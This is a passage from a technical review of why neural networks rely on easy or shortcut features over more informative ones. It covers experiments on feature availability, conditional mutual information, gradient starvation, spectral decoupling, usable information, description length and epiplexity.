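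The error rate shows that the networks made little use of the harder features. A network that guesses whenever the linear feature doesn't indicate the label will be wrong on about 5% of examples, which is close to what Shah and colleagues observed. Any one of the seven-band features would have been enough to classify those examples correctly. Accuracy on the training set was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature left ambiguous, instead of learning a rule that also worked on new ones.

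Shah and colleagues also tried a linear feature that reveals the label only half the time and therefore carries 0.5 bits. Individual networks reached 75% accuracy, and averaging up to ten of them did not help, because they all relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes. The training set for this experiment was deliberately small, which may have further disadvantaged the harder features.

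In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary inputs, a five-layer network also relied more on the less informative feature. They kept the XOR's agreement with the label at 90%, trained the network on 256 examples, and then tested its reliance on each feature using data in which the other was uninformative.

The network relied on the XOR when the easy feature was weakly predictive. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network switched to it well before the two were equally predictive. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it than on the XOR, although it carried 0.278 bits, about half as much as the XOR. The easy feature in the three-bit problem is more predictive than that, so a network trained in the same way would probably also rely on it more than on the XOR. The switch might occur at a different point with more training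 examples.

The easy feature was fairly decodable from the last hidden layer even when it was irrelevant to the label, but the XOR was reliably decodable only when the network used it. A nonlinear classifier did little better at recovering an unused XOR.

### Learned first, then partly abandoned

In one version of this experiment, the easy feature agrees with the label 65% of the time. It then carries about 0.066 bits of information about the label, an eighth of what the XOR carries. If mutual information determined the learning order, the network should clearly learn the XOR first.

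Hermann and Lampinen tracked both features through training, averaging over five runs. Before training, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature from the network with about 75% accuracy, but could decode the XOR only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first. Its use of that feature and the feature's decodability both spiked early, then declined as the network learned the XOR.

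The ranking predicts the wrong learning order here, even though the features differ greatly in how informative they are. It predicts reliance better, since the networks relied mainly on the XOR when the easy feature had low predictivity. The ranking would therefore seem to work if a researcher tested only the finished network, but not if they tested only an early checkpoint.

The trained network still fell short of the perfect reasoner. Its use of the easy feature never dropped to chance, and its score on the XOR test stayed below 80%.

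Shah and colleagues tried the reverse order, starting with a network that already relied only on the hard, seven-band features. They blended its weights with random ones and trained the result on data that also contained a noiseless linear feature. When the pretrained weights made up half of the blend or less, the final network relied only on the linear feature. When they made up more than half, it still relied partly on the seven-band features.

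Even when Shah and colleagues started from the pretrained weights without any blending, further training added some reliance on the linear feature. They suggest this happened because the starting network still had some training loss left to remove. Learning a hard feature first therefore partly protects that feature, but an easier one can still take over some of its role.

### An easy feature that narrows down the label

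In the experiments described so far, the network can use either the easy feature or the hard one to predict the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) instead studies an easy feature that only narrows down the possible labels.

In one of Du's datasets, the labels are car, truck, cat and dog, and each photograph comes with a handwritten digit. During training, one digit appears only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. Du calls this imbalanced label coupling. The photograph ranks first because it determines the label and so carries 2 bits of information about it, while the digit carries 1 bit.

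Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. The digit 1 had appeared only with cars and cats. When it was paired with a picture of a dog, the network classified the image as "cat" 99% of the time. Across all images with a 1, it classified 99.7% as "car" or "cat".

Du repeated the experiment with other pairs, some of which used the simplest inputs, small black images with one white corner. The accuracy below is the share of test images that the network labeled according to the part that determined the label in training.

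| Part that only narrows down the label | Part that determines the label | Accuracy on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | Photograph | 49.4% |
| Photograph | Digit | 99.2% |
| White corner | Digit | 50.0% |
| Digit | White corner | 100.0% |

Half of the combinations contradict the pairing used in training, so a network that always followed the narrowing part would score about 50%. The networks scored about 50% whenever the narrowing part was the simpler one. When the simpler part determined the label, the networks did not use the other part. In those cases the simpler feature also has the higher mutual information with the label, so only the first and third rows test the ranking.

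The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. A network trained on the photographs alone reached only 87.75% accuracy, and cats and dogs are easy to confuse. In Du's training data, the digit always separated cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so relying on it was a sensible way to make up for mistakes in classifying the photographs.

That explanation doesn't work as well for the third row. The second row shows that a network can read digits almost perfectly, so the white corner added little information about the label beyond what the digit gave. The network still followed the corner when the two conflicted.

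Du also checked how much information about the photograph reached the network's last layer. Retraining that layer on freely mixed images raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below 87.75%, so some of the detail needed to identify the photograph had apparently been lost before the last layer. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals almost 97% of the time without retraining.

Du describes the networks as using features in sequence, from simple to complex, like a decision tree. This describes how the trained networks' answers depend on the input, but it doesn't establish that the networks learned the features in that order.

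### Varying scale and nesting separately

An XOR differs from a single bit in several ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Hermann and colleagues instead used two features of the same kind, a shortcut and a core feature, and changed how they placed them in the input. These are the normally distributed features described earlier with the reliance score. At predictivities of 85% and 90%, they carry roughly 0.51 and 0.65 bits of information about the label.

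They multiplied each feature by a scale factor and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Here z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core features, w_s and w_c are the random directions, and α_s and α_c are the scales. The main network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained for 100 epochs on 3,200 examples.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. Hermann and colleagues also report that networks can prefer the shortcut even when it is less predictive, if its scale is large enough. They found similar patterns when the features were more weakly and more strongly correlated.

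A network can be biased toward the shortcut and still rely more on the core feature. At predictivities of 85% and 90%, the optimal classifier scores about −0.69, so a network's bias must exceed 0.69 before it follows the shortcut more often than the core feature. The paper plots the decision boundary of one network with a bias of 0.53. At these predictivities, a network with that bias would use the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does, but would still rely more on the core feature.

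Depth and nonlinearity both increased the bias. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the core feature and a predictivity of 85%. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than otherwise identical linear ones when both features had a predictivity of 90% and the ratio of their scales was 32. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks had relatively little.

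Hermann and colleagues also varied how deeply the features were nested while keeping their scales equal. They passed both features through a simple nonlinear function, then sent only the core feature through additional random layers. The networks were biased toward the less nested feature. This supports the idea that scale isn't the only thing that makes a feature available, although each result averages only three runs.

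Training stopped after 100 epochs, so these experiments can't fully distinguish a feature the network would never use from one it was learning slowly. A core feature with a very small scale could well be the second kind.

### What the kernel theorems establish

Hermann and colleagues support their experiments with an analysis of very wide two-layer networks in the kernel regime. The two features have scales a₁ and a₂, and their class averages lie at distances μ₁ and μ₂ from zero, which increase with predictivity. They measure reliance on a feature by how much the shape of the fitted function changes when that feature's scale changes slightly.

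For a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

The network is biased towards the feature with the larger scale if the sign is positive, and towards the other feature if it is negative. If the features are equally predictive, then μ₁ = μ₂ and the two brackets always have the same sign, so the network is biased towards the feature with the larger scale.

If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the sign is positive, indicating a bias towards the shortcut, only when the shortcut's scale is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. When the ratio is between 1 and 1.24, the sign is negative and the bias is towards the core feature. As in the covariance rule, a larger scale can make up for lower predictivity.

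The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, which turns out to be tiny. The sensitivities to the two features first differ at the ninth derivative. If the features are equally strong (a₁μ₁ = a₂μ₂), the paper's formulas imply that doubling the scale of one lowers the similarity between the old and new functions by less than one part in a million. The biases in the experiments were far larger, so this mechanism alone probably can't explain them. Simulations with the exact ReLU kernel reproduced the predicted directions, which supports the approximations but doesn't settle how large the effect is.

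For a linear network, the corresponding theorem gives a sensitivity of zero at any scale. The theorem describes how the fitted solution responds to rescaling, not how quickly the network learns each feature. It is therefore consistent with the earlier diagonal network result, where doubling the easy feature's scale reversed the learning order but left the final function unchanged.

The theorem also doesn't fully justify calling linear networks unbiased. It assumes that the examples of each class cluster tightly around a single point, which leaves the linear kernel with only one pattern to fit. Changing a feature's scale then only changes the size of this pattern, which the sensitivity measure ignores. In terms of the original features, the pattern gives each one a weight proportional to a²μ, so doubling a feature's scale quadruples its weight. The experiments used data with realistic spread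 within each class, so they are better evidence that linear networks have little bias.

### From circles and squares to photographs

Hermann and colleagues then tested whether a feature's pixel footprint, the area it takes up in an image, has a similar effect to scale. Each image contained a circle and a square at random positions, with the circle's colour encoding the shortcut and the square's colour encoding the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on images in which the circle was up to five times as large as the square.

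When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. With the circle four times as large, the network was still biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. Enlarging the circle doesn't change the information in its colour, so the mutual information ranking can't explain the effect of size.

For more natural images, they used the land and water birds described earlier. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on pictures whose bird and background matched and fell on those with a mismatch. The optimal classifier was much less sensitive to the background. Celebrity photographs gave a similar result when the task was to predict the label "Attractive" and the other feature was whether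 the person was smiling.

The optimal classifier has an advantage because it is given the true bird type and background, while the network has to infer both from pixels after training on only 1,200 pictures. Suppose the network recognises the background perfectly but the bird type only 85% of the time, and the background predicts the label 90% of the time. When the predicted bird type and the background indicate different labels, the background is the better guess. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a reasonable response to poor bird recognition.

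Hermann and colleagues also manipulated the pictures directly, with at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Accuracy on clashing pictures improved when they enlarged the bird, or when they removed patches of the background, converted it to greyscale, blurred it, or added noise to it. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was also sensitive to these changes after they retrained only its last layer.

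Enlarging the bird makes it easier to recognise, so this change affects both features. Changing only the background is a cleaner test, although a grey or noisy background may also make land harder to distinguish from water. The label would still depend as much on whether the background is land or water, but the network could extract less of that information.

### Does availability explain anything?

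The concept of availability risks being circular. Hermann and colleagues define it as the factors that make a model likely to use a feature "more so than a purely statistical account would predict". Under that definition, saying that a network relies too much on a feature because the feature is highly available only restates the observation. They reason this way in their first test with birds, where they find more reliance on the background than its predictivity justifies and conclude that the background must be more available.

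Their other experiments avoid the problem by setting a feature's scale, nesting or size before training, so the prediction that the network would favour the larger or less nested feature could have turned out false. Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces also avoids the problem, because it depends only on the data.

These measures capture different properties. Doubling a linear feature's scale can make a network rely on it more, but a decision boundary based on that feature still needs only one straight piece. Ranking features by availability requires a way to combine such properties, and none of these experiments provides one.

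Footprint is not a general measure of availability. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks classified images by individual pixels that predicted the label, rather than by the larger content of the image. One pixel takes up about 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image, so by footprint it should be one of the least available features.

A predictive pixel may have an advantage because its position is fixed and its relation to the label is simple. A network wouldn't need to find an object or combine many pixels to use it. The circles and squares appeared at random positions, so neither had this advantage. Footprint is therefore useful for comparing features that are otherwise alike, but not for comparing a pixel with a shape.

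Decodability from the untrained network is a more promising general measure because it applies to any labelled feature and can be computed before training. It correctly predicted the preferences among colour, shape and texture, and Hermann and Lampinen recommend it as a way to guess which features a network might use that requires little computation. But the easy feature with 65% predictivity was also more decodable than the XOR before training, yet the network came to rely mainly on the XOR. Initial decodability predicted which feature the network learned first, but predicting which one it finally relied on also required knowing how well each feature predicted the label.

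## Features that repeat each other or are informative only together

Predictivity and mutual information describe each feature in isolation, but a network can use features together. Ranking features one at a time can therefore go wrong even if every score is exact. This can happen through redundancy, where features repeat each other's information, or synergy, where they carry information only in combination. Both occur in the three-bit problem.

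### Redundancy and synergy in the three-bit problem

Suppose the candidates also include the noisy copy of the hard feature described earlier, which ranks second with 0.471 bits. The copy adds no information about the label once the hard feature is known, so keeping the top two features gives 0.531 bits, the same as the hard feature alone. Keeping the hard and easy features would give 0.681 bits.

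The easy and hard features overlap as well, though neither is a copy of the other. Their separate scores add up to 0.921 bits, which is 0.240 more than they carry together. Both usually match the label, so they agree with each other 78% of the time, and much of what one reveals the other has already revealed. How much each adds depends on which is known first:

| Known first | Information from the first | Added by the second | Total |
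|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 0.390 bits | 0.291 bits | 0.681 bits |
| Hard feature | 0.531 bits | 0.150 bits | 0.681 bits |

The two bits of the XOR are the opposite case, because they carry 0.531 bits of information about the label together and none separately. The ranking therefore identifies them as informative only if someone lists the pair as a candidate.

Scoring every pair is feasible for small inputs. An input of 100 bits has 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 examples the best-scoring useless pair would reach about 0.014 bits by chance, so the XOR would stand out. But there are 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, and a parity of four bits can't be detected in any smaller group.

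### Ranking features by what they add

A natural fix is to rank features greedily. The first feature is the one with the most mutual information with the labels, the second is the one with the most conditional mutual information given the first, and so on until no remaining feature adds information about the labels. Brown and colleagues prove that each step gives the largest possible increase in the likelihood of the labels, or equivalently the largest fall in an ideal classifier's loss.

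On the list with the noisy copy, this gives the hard feature first, then the easy one, and never the copy. The diagonal linear network learned these features in the same order when the XOR was given as a single bit and all features had the same scale.

If the list contains only the three input bits, the greedy method picks the first and then stops, because neither of the others adds anything by itself. It ends with 0.390 of the 0.681 bits of information. Working backwards from all three input bits avoids this problem. Removing the first loses 0.150 bits of information and removing either of the others loses 0.291, so a researcher who wanted to keep two input bits would drop the first and keep the XOR pair.

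Working backwards, by scoring each feature on what it adds to all the others, can also mislead. If every feature has an exact duplicate, none of them adds anything, so they all look useless. Brown and colleagues call such features weakly relevant, meaning that each is informative given some subset of the others but not given all of them.

A greedy ranking always starts with the feature that has the most mutual information with the label, because there is nothing yet to condition on. Conditioning can therefore improve predictions about which features a network learns later, but not about which one it learns first.

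### Rules that approximate conditional information

Exact conditional information is hard to estimate. According to Brown and colleagues, about 100 examples should be more than enough for the mutual information between two binary variables. But conditioning on ten binary features divides the data into 1,024 groups, and most groups would contain few examples or none. Researchers have therefore proposed many rules that look at only two features at a time. Brown and colleagues showed that many of these rules approximate the same identity. For a candidate F and a set S of features already chosen,

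I(F;Y|S) = I(F;Y) − I(F;S) + I(F;S|Y).

The first term is the candidate's own information about the label, and the second subtracts the candidate's overlap with the chosen features. The third adds back the dependence between them that remains within each class. For the last bit of the XOR, with the second bit already chosen, the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.531 bits. Correlated features are therefore not always redundant.

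Two of the best-known rules are mRMR ("minimum redundancy, maximum relevance") and joint mutual information, or JMI:

mRMR(F) = I(F;Y) − average of I(F;G) over the chosen features G

JMI(F) = average of I(F;Y|G) over the chosen features G

(JMI's original form is a sum of the information that F and each G carry together, which ranks candidates in the same order.) The mRMR rule leaves out the third term, which amounts to assuming that features are unrelated within each class. That holds for the easy and hard features but not for the two bits of the XOR:

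| Candidate | Already chosen | Score alone | Exact addition | mRMR | JMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | Hard feature | 0.390 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Noisy copy of the hard feature | Hard feature | 0.471 | 0 | −0.361 | 0 |
| Third bit | First and second bits | 0 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.266 |

JMI comes close on the third bit only because the second bit is already in the set. JMI would give a greedy search no basis for adding the second bit.

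Brown and colleagues tested the rules on two datasets from a feature selection contest, both of which include useless features added as decoys. GISETTE is a handwriting task with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples. MADELON is an artificial task with 500 features and 2,000 training examples, built so that features have to be judged jointly. A nearest-neighbour classifier used the chosen features, with these error rates on new data:

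| Rule | GISETTE | MADELON |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, one feature at a time | 4.18% | 10.78% |
| mRMR | 2.94% | 35.83% |
| JMI | 3.51% | 9.50% |
| Estimated conditional information given all chosen features | 8.06% | 21.39% |

The rule that would be best with unlimited data did worst on GISETTE. It stopped after 13 features because all the others appeared equally irrelevant. Brown and colleagues had divided each feature into ten bins, so four features had 10,000 possible combinations of values, more than the number of examples.

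On MADELON, 82% of the features that mRMR selected were decoys. Ranking features one at a time did nearly as well as JMI, so the useful features must have carried some information individually, unlike the bits of an exact XOR. mRMR probably did poorly because it penalised the useful features for being correlated with each other and did not account for the information they carried jointly.

Across 15 other datasets, JMI had the best average rank for accuracy, while the one-at-a-time ranking changed least when the data was resampled. Brown and colleagues recommend JMI in general, and the one-at-a-time ranking as a first step when data is extremely scarce. Their tests compare ways to choose features for a classifier, but don't show what a network does when it has all the features.

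### A test with pairs of digits

Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, applied conditional information to learning itself. If a network has already learned k − 1 features, they define the signal for learning the next one as

signal(f_k) = I(Y; f_k | f_1, …, f_(k−1)).

The signals of successive features add up to the information the features carry together about the label, which can't exceed the label's entropy H(Y). So at least one of k features must have a signal of at most H(Y)/k. With a balanced binary label and 50 features, that limit is 0.02 bits, however large the dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that some features must be very hard to learn from labels alone, and call this feature competition.

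The bound is a mathematical fact, but the conclusion also requires that features with weak signals be hard to learn, which isn't always true. If we add the three bits to the feature set one at a time, the second has zero signal, yet a network has to use it to compute the XOR.

To test the connection, Song and colleagues placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name only the left one. Separate subnetworks processed the two digits. The experiment had two controls:

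- With probability 1 − ρ_l, noise replaced the left digit.
- With probability ρ_r, the right digit belonged to the same class as the left one. Otherwise it was random.

The right digit helps the network only when noise has replaced the left one, so its signal is (1 − ρ_l) times its mutual information with the left label. If ρ_r is 0.5, that mutual information is about 0.90 bits, so the signal is 0.45 bits if noise replaces half of the left digits, 0.09 bits if it replaces a tenth, and zero if it replaces none.

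After training, Song and colleagues froze the network and trained a logistic regression to identify the right-hand digit from the network's features. Across settings, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the signal. With ρ_r held fixed, accuracy fell as the left-hand digit became more reliable. Fixing ρ_r also fixes the right-hand digit's mutual information with the label, so a ranking that scores features one at a time can't explain the drop. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that how often a second feature matched the label hardly affected how well it could be decoded.

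This is good evidence that conditional information predicts how well a network learns a second feature when another is available, but it is little evidence about which feature the network learns first. Song and colleagues tested only trained networks, and the two digits were equally hard to extract, so the experiment didn't compare a more informative feature with one that was easier to extract.

The test also measured whether a digit could be decoded from the network, which doesn't show that the network used it. A digit can be decodable without any training. In another experiment, the two digits were unrelated and the left one was always intact, so the right-hand digit's signal was zero. A classifier could identify the right-hand digit with 84.3% accuracy from a convolutional network before training, but with only 67.9% accuracy afterward, because learning the left digit had made the right-hand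 one harder to decode. Three networks trained without labels, including one that learned to reconstruct its input, improved on their untrained versions and reached about 90% to 91%.

### Gradient starvation

A network may also fail to use a second feature whose conditional information is well above zero. Gradient starvation is one explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

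The cross-entropy loss causes this. With two labels, the gradient from an example at the network's output is equal in size to the probability the network gives the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.01 once the network gives the right label a probability of 99%, whichever feature it used to get there. After that, the example contributes little to learning any other feature it contains.

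Suppose again that the network in the three-bit problem receives the XOR as a single bit, coded as +1 or −1. At the start, the gradient on its weight is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the network first learns to use the easy feature with the right confidence, the average probability it gives to the wrong label falls from 0.5 to 0.255, so the gradient falls to about 0.20. The network still learns the hard feature, but more slowly, because the easy feature gets 15% of examples wrong.

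If the network instead memorises those examples before it learns the hard feature, and assigns 99% probability to every correct training label, the gradient falls to 0.008, a fiftieth of its starting value. The hard feature would still add 0.291 bits on new examples, where memorised answers don't help. But it adds almost nothing on the training set, just as no feature adds information once a patient number has identified the example.

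Something like this may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the noisy linear feature and made little use of the seven-band features, even though each could have added 0.1 bits.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define when one feature starves another. They study networks in the kernel regime and split the network's response to the training data into perpendicular directions, which they call features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove this happens when two weakly coupled features differ in strength and the network is trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

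A feature's strength can depend on the scale of the inputs, so a less informative feature can starve a more informative one. The definition is also about the end of training, while the 2018 result was about the speed of learning.

The theorem covers only two features in a simplified network, but Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small ordinary one. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow gap, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding several standard forms of regularisation didn't restore the curved boundary.

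Starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature works equally well on new data.

### Penalising confident outputs

Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's output ŷ, the log-odds of its answer:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) ŷ².

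Very confident answers now increase the penalty by more than they reduce the rest of the loss. If λ is 0.1, the best output for an example considered alone is a log-odds of about 1.63, or 84% confidence in the right label. In the simplified theory, every training example ends up at this value, and the network's response to one feature no longer depends on the strength of another.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, where images are labelled by whether the digit is below 5, but 25% of the labels are wrong. They combined two training sets, in which colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of images respectively. In the test set, colour matches the label for only 10% of images.

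| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both learned colour, since both scored 9.4% on images that contained colour but no digit. But the ordinary network made its predictions with almost complete confidence. Spectral decoupling lowered that confidence, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour.

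It is less clear whether this result shows a cure for starvation. If the two training sets are equally large, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Colour carries 0.390 bits about the label and shape 0.189, of which about 0.098 remain once colour is known. The most accurate classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagree, and would get only 10% of the test images right, fewer than the ordinary network did. Spectral decoupling succeeded by favouring shape, the less informative feature, which greatly reduced training accuracy. The theory does not describe the resulting network either, because in the theory every training example ends up correctly classified.

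The preference for shape came partly from tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test images to choose the settings for this task, which is also how the methods they compared against were tuned. They acknowledge that this isn't valid in general and present the result as evidence that one can control which features a network learns.

The task on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version of the penalty used here pulled outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero and had four settings to tune. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) supports the method in that field, but in one experiment it tuned the four-setting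 version directly on test data.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, object to this kind of tuning because a method can then do well by exploiting the biases it is supposed to overcome. They compared several methods using the same network and the same search over settings for each dataset. On CelebA, spectral decoupling averaged 88.6% across groups, against 80.3% for ordinary training. On questions about photographs, it scored 46.9% against 44.8%. Both comparisons rest on single runs.

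It made no improvement on their Biased MNIST dataset, where it scored 41.3% compared with 42.0%. In that dataset the digit determines the label, but seven other properties, including background colour and texture, each match the label in 70% of training images. Each of these properties carries about 1.5 bits of information about the label, compared with 3.3 for the digit. If they vary independently within each class, at least four of the seven match the label in 87% of training images. Features that are each much less informative than the digit can therefore together leave it little information to add, and a ranking of single features would not show this.

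Later results also vary widely between datasets. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) fixed the penalty at 0.1 and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. Spectral decoupling scored 94.1% on land and water birds, but 52.1% on a version of CelebA and 58.6% on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading. Among methods that, like spectral decoupling, needed no labels for the misleading features, the best scored 84.9% on the same version of CelebA and 80.8% on UrbanCars. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so these figures don't show how much the penalty itself helped.

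## Ranking features by information and by the cost of extracting them

Conditional information corrects for features that repeat each other, but it does not measure how hard a feature is for a network to extract. If the XOR replaced the third bit in the three-bit problem, a linear model could read the hard feature from a single bit, but the feature's score would still be 0.531 bits.

The same holds for any reversible recoding. If t is an invertible function, then I(t(F);Y) = I(F;Y), because knowing t(F) amounts to knowing F. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) discusses the extreme case of encryption, using messages encrypted with RSA, whose encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted messages have the same mutual information with any label as the plain ones, but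 they are almost useless to a real classifier. A mutual information ranking would still put an encrypted copy of the best feature in joint first place.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' solution is to restrict the predictor. A researcher first chooses a predictive family V, which is a set of allowed models, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about the label is then the lowest average loss that a model in V can reach:

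H_V(Y|F) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y|F) over all models f in V.

The usable information is the improvement over the best model in V that ignores F:

I_V(F→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|F).

The family V must include the option of ignoring the input, so the score is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

With linear classifiers as V, the easy feature has 0.390 bits of usable information. The two bits of the XOR have none if the input supplies them separately, but 0.531 bits if it supplies their precomputed XOR. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though no processing of the input can raise its mutual information with the label. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing only makes existing information easier to use. Inside a network, a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way can likewise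 have high mutual information with the label but low usable information (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026).

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Subtracting a classifier's held-out loss from H(Y) estimates usable information directly, because the definition includes the classifier's limits, but it gives only a lower bound on mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, if the model family V isn't too rich and its models never assign extremely small probabilities.

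V is hard to choose. A network with one hidden layer can compute an XOR, so if V contains every function that the network can express, the hard feature scores 0.531 bits again and the ranking is the same as the one by mutual information. Usable information identifies the features that a model can extract, but it doesn't measure how much data a network needs to learn them.

### Description length

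Description length does account for how hard a feature is to extract. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If they shared a good model, each label would take −log₂ p(y|x) bits, which is the cross-entropy loss. Since the receiver has no model yet, the sender also needs bits to convey one, and the description length is the total.

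Sending the weights of a neural network would be very wasteful. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe an alternative called the online or prequential code, which communicates the model indirectly:

1. The two sides agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
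3. Both sides train the same model on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the third step until the receiver has every label.

If a model can learn a feature from a few examples, all but the first few blocks of labels take few bits to encode. The number of bits attributable to the model alone is the total minus the number that the final model would have needed for all the labels.

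Suppose there are 1,600 examples, with blocks ending at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Suppose also that a network learns the easy feature from 100 examples but does no better than chance on the hard one until it has seen 800.

| Feature | Labels sent at 1 bit each | Remaining labels | Total | Total if the final model had been available from the start | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
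| Easy | 100 bits | 1,500 × 0.610 = 915 bits | 1,015 bits | 976 bits | 39 bits |
| Hard | 800 bits | 800 × 0.469 = 375 bits | 1,175 bits | 750 bits | 425 bits |

The hard feature's model costs about 11 times as much, and its total is longer even though the feature is more informative.

Voita and Titov used the code to study ELMo, a pretrained language model. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. In a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a classifier can only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, the code length was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. A different code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the classifier's weights, gave 163,000 and 267,000 bits. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the layer encoded the random tags better, because accuracy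 was 96.3% for the random tags and 93.7% for the real ones.

These numbers still depend on the classifier. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing the type of classifier with the highest Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it gives to the observed labels, averaged over its possible weights. This favours the simplest type that explains the labels well enough. The paper warns against judging how easily a feature can be extracted only by how well a linear classifier does, since a small nonlinear one may fit some features much better. But to predict what a particular network will learn, the relevant measure is how hard each feature is for that network to extract, with its own starting weights and training procedure.

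### Epiplexity

The description length of a dataset also depends on how much computation the model may use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this into the definition. For a dataset X and a time limit T, they consider all programs P that run within the limit and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which covers whatever looks random to an observer with that much time. For predicting labels from a feature, the program receives F as an input, which gives the conditional versions S_T(Y|F) and H_T(Y|F).

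A pseudorandom generator shows how the two quantities differ. It might stretch a random 128-bit key into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is only 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for fast programs, such an output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, here about a million bits, and almost no epiplexity. Similarly, the label still depends on a feature that has been encrypted, but a time-limited observer finds nothing to learn.

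They also trained language models to predict the outcome of simple cellular automata. Each one starts from a random row of 64 black or white cells and updates every cell 48 times according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under every rule, the first row determines the last and so carries all the information about it. Yet the models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving with more computation on rule 54, the only one of the three with high epiplexity.

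Searching all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and look for the model size and amount of training data that give the shortest total within the time limit. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, which is the prequential model cost from the example above. This estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it isn't a strict bound. A more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

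Epiplexity alone would rank features poorly, because it is almost zero both for a useless feature and for a single bit that always matches the label. It reflects only how hard a feature is to extract, so the ranking must add the uncertainty about the label that remains once the feature is known, H_T(Y|F).

### When the more informative feature pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this sum into a prediction about which feature a trained network relies on. They treat the network as a two-part compressor, which ends up with whichever model p minimises

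L(p) + N × (average loss of p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and N is the number of training examples. The first part is a fixed cost, and the second grows with the dataset.

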